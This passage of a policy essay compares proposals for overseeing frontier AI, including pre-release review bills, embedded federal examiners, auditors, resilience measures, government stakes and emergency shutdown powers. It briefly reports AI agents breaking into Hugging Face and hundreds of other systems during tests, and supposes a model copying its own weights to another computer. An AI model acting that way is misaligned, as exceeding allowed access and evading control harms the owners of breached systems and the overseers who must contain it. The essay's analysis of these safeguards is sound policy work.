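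The judge and the high threshold protect developers from officials who might act arbitrarily or too cautiously. But people who worry about fast-moving accidents will object that a model could do harm in hours while a court may need days to decide. Others will object to Anthropic writing the rules for its own industry. The framework behind the bill partly addresses the fear that big companies want to crush small ones, because it covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It therefore wouldn't cover a small company with a dangerous model.

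The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Lawler, a Republican, would have the NSA review AI models before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June plan for federal rules, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. Under this plan, developers could also release a model once the deadline for its mandatory evaluation had passed, and the evaluator could not block a release even if it finished in time, as the Institute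 for Security and Technology (2026) points out.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's agency | The agency, with outside validation | The agency, subject to the courts | An emergency order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The model stays available |
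| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, through the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release it |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model stays unreleased |

A deadline stops officials from blocking a model by never finishing its review. But if an agency can complete one review a month and six companies submit models on the same day, it would examine only two within a 60-day limit, and the other four could go on sale unchecked. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same general point about OpenAI's plan, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline therefore works well only with a well-funded agency, which today's CAISI is not.

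Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act avoids that problem by requiring approval before release, which makes it a licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills, FRONTIER and SAFE. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues that federal rules must replace state ones because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That is a fair objection to fifty different tests, but state law is also a safeguard if the federal agency does nothing.

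Trump could veto any of these bills. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Examiners inside the laboratory

A review just before release comes too late for some dangers. A spy can steal a model while the developer is still training it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

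*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would therefore put federal examiners inside the companies. The government already does this at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models. While a company was still building a model, they would check whether the safeguards were adequate.

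They would work from a published scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. It would work like biosafety levels, which require much stricter precautions in a laboratory that handles Ebola than in one that handles harmless bacteria.

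Such a scale would address the criticism of secret thresholds. Tech Policy Press points out that American export rules for years publicly stated which encryption key lengths they covered, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Developers could likewise know what level of hacking ability in a model triggers a review without seeing the test questions.

However, the comparison with biosafety has limits. Ebola's danger changes little from year to year, but a model can become more dangerous in an afternoon if someone finds a jailbreak or its developer connects it to new tools. Examiners would have to reassess the model after such changes, so having them on site is an advantage.

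The framework keeps examiners out of content moderation and business decisions to reassure people who fear censorship. It also adds liability for companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work if they knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent what their systems can do. But it does not specify who could stop a release if a company ignored its examiners, or where a company could appeal, and it has no provisions for allies who fear losing access.

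The SAFE AI Act would combine embedded examiners with powers to restrict AI development and release. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, so if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the first examiners would face very different models from those Congress had in mind.

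Private auditors are the alternative to government examiners, but they have a different problem because the companies they examine often choose them. Rif Saurous of the non-profit METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. In November, a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

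Government examiners depend less on the company than private auditors do, but more on the White House. Using both would help because if a private auditor found a model safe and a federal examiner wanted it banned, a court could compare their reports and would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can take a form that others can verify, report and independently audit. This answers critics who think control must mean trusting either a company or an official, but not those who think a constraint is too weak. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test the law required without knowing whether the tests were any good.

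### Repairing instead of restricting

The Stimson Center would put less effort into deciding who may use a model and more into making attacks fail. It wants faster software repairs, more money for the people who make them, and systems that detect intruders by their unusual behaviour, even when nobody knows which flaw they used. These measures can be justified without an emergency. They also work against criminals who use open-weight models, whom an American list of trusted users cannot stop.

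This is a good answer to critics who fear concentrated power or who live in countries left off the lists. It is much weaker for biology, because a water company can install a patch overnight but nobody can immunise a billion people that quickly. It also does not satisfy those who think attackers will get better models before small organisations replace their old equipment.

The Stimson Center also argues that restriction takes money and attention away from defence. The argument about money is not very convincing. The administration proposed cutting CISA by $700 million for 2027. A well-equipped CAISI would cost about an eighth of that, so Congress could use the same $700 million to fund proper testing and reverse most of the cut. Senators proposed extra money and staffing protections for CISA in November, according to MeriTalk. Officials' attention may be scarcer, since they spent much of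 June on one company's two models.

Restriction and resilience conflict most over open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Defenders everywhere would get a good tool they could run themselves, and fewer would depend on Chinese models. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models.

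An American open model could be safer in ordinary use, but a determined attacker could remove its safeguards. The evaluators would therefore have to judge what the model could do without them. Its ability to find software flaws may often be acceptable, but approval should be much harder to get for a model that can design pathogens.

This disagreement will get worse if very capable AI eventually runs on ordinary computers. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a coming clash between security hawks, who cannot tolerate what the state's enemies would do with such AI, and people who find the likely controls almost as appalling. The hawks should hope that resilience works, because controlling everyone's computer would take far more government power than controlling a few data centres.

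Excluded countries can also take more modest steps. A University of Surrey paper on the June shutdown recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, and that they keep funding basic security. Rasser also wants allies to recognise American security reviews, starting with the ten governments in an existing international network on measuring and evaluating AI, so that companies don't have to repeat the same tests in every country. But Washington could still cut off an ally that recognises its reviews, so the ally would need a guarantee of access too.

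### Government shares and nationalisation

In June 2026, Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in the leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the plan as still in flux. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund whose returns could go to American households. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics.

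Neither a dividend nor government shareholding is mainly about security. A dividend might be a good way to share the profits from AI, but it doesn't keep terrorists from getting a model. Shares with enough votes could give officials a say over releases, but a testing law could do the same for every company, with published rules.

Ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate badly. Suppose it held 10% of a company worth $1 trillion. If banning a dangerous model cut the company's value by 5%, the ban would cost the government $5 billion. Banning a rival's model might raise the value of the government's shares. Officials could resist these incentives, but it would be better to avoid creating them.

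Since then, the government has mainly dealt with these companies in other ways. Neither the September accord nor the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would have the state buy or replace private developers.

Full nationalisation is much harder to justify. The best argument for it is that private companies cannot keep foreign intelligence services from stealing their weights. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that China is already doing so. But he suggests a milder measure, a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, which he thinks members of both parties would support. RAND has studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for lessons that AI laboratories could use. In those three industries, private companies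 hold dangerous material or sensitive data under rules that the state enforces.

Nationalisation would pass the test only if this approach failed. If laboratories kept losing their model weights despite compulsory standards and help from intelligence agencies, it would be reasonable to ask whether the state could guard them better. Supporters would need evidence that it could. They would also have to explain how a single government project would catch the mistakes that rival laboratories can now expose in each other's work, and why China would not see the project as a bid for dominance.

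### Remedies that also work for accidents

Some measures protect against spies, criminals and misbehaving models without anyone needing to know which is the threat. Suppose a model's weights occupy 1,000 gigabytes, and the research servers that hold them can send out only one gigabyte a day. A thief, whether Chinese or American, would need nearly three years to copy all the weights, and so would a model trying to copy itself to another computer.

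The same is true of keeping test systems off the internet, recording what agents do and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. But vetting customers by nationality would not have helped Hugging Face.

Casper's interviewer notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. These accidents have already led to proposals that do not assume an adversary. Britain has considered making tests compulsory before deployment, after agents crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. A hospital could then seek compensation from the developer without proving that anyone intended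 an attack.

Newsom's panel recommended several such measures for California. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These duties would also help with misuse. If a foreign group hijacked a company's agents, the company would need to be able to shut them down and other companies would need to be warned.

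Even Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington, who describe advanced AI as a strategic national asset, argue for independent oversight in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (2026). A government that treats a model as an asset has reason to protect it from spies, but also to make sure the model doesn't break into the government's own ministries.

Measures against accidents also involve politics. The panel would also let California's officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. That power would not treat people differently by nationality, but officials would still have to decide what counts as dangerous and as a refusal. In June, the White House and Anthropic could not agree on either. A useful law would define both terms, require officials to show a judge their evidence within days, and lift the shutdown if they failed to do so.
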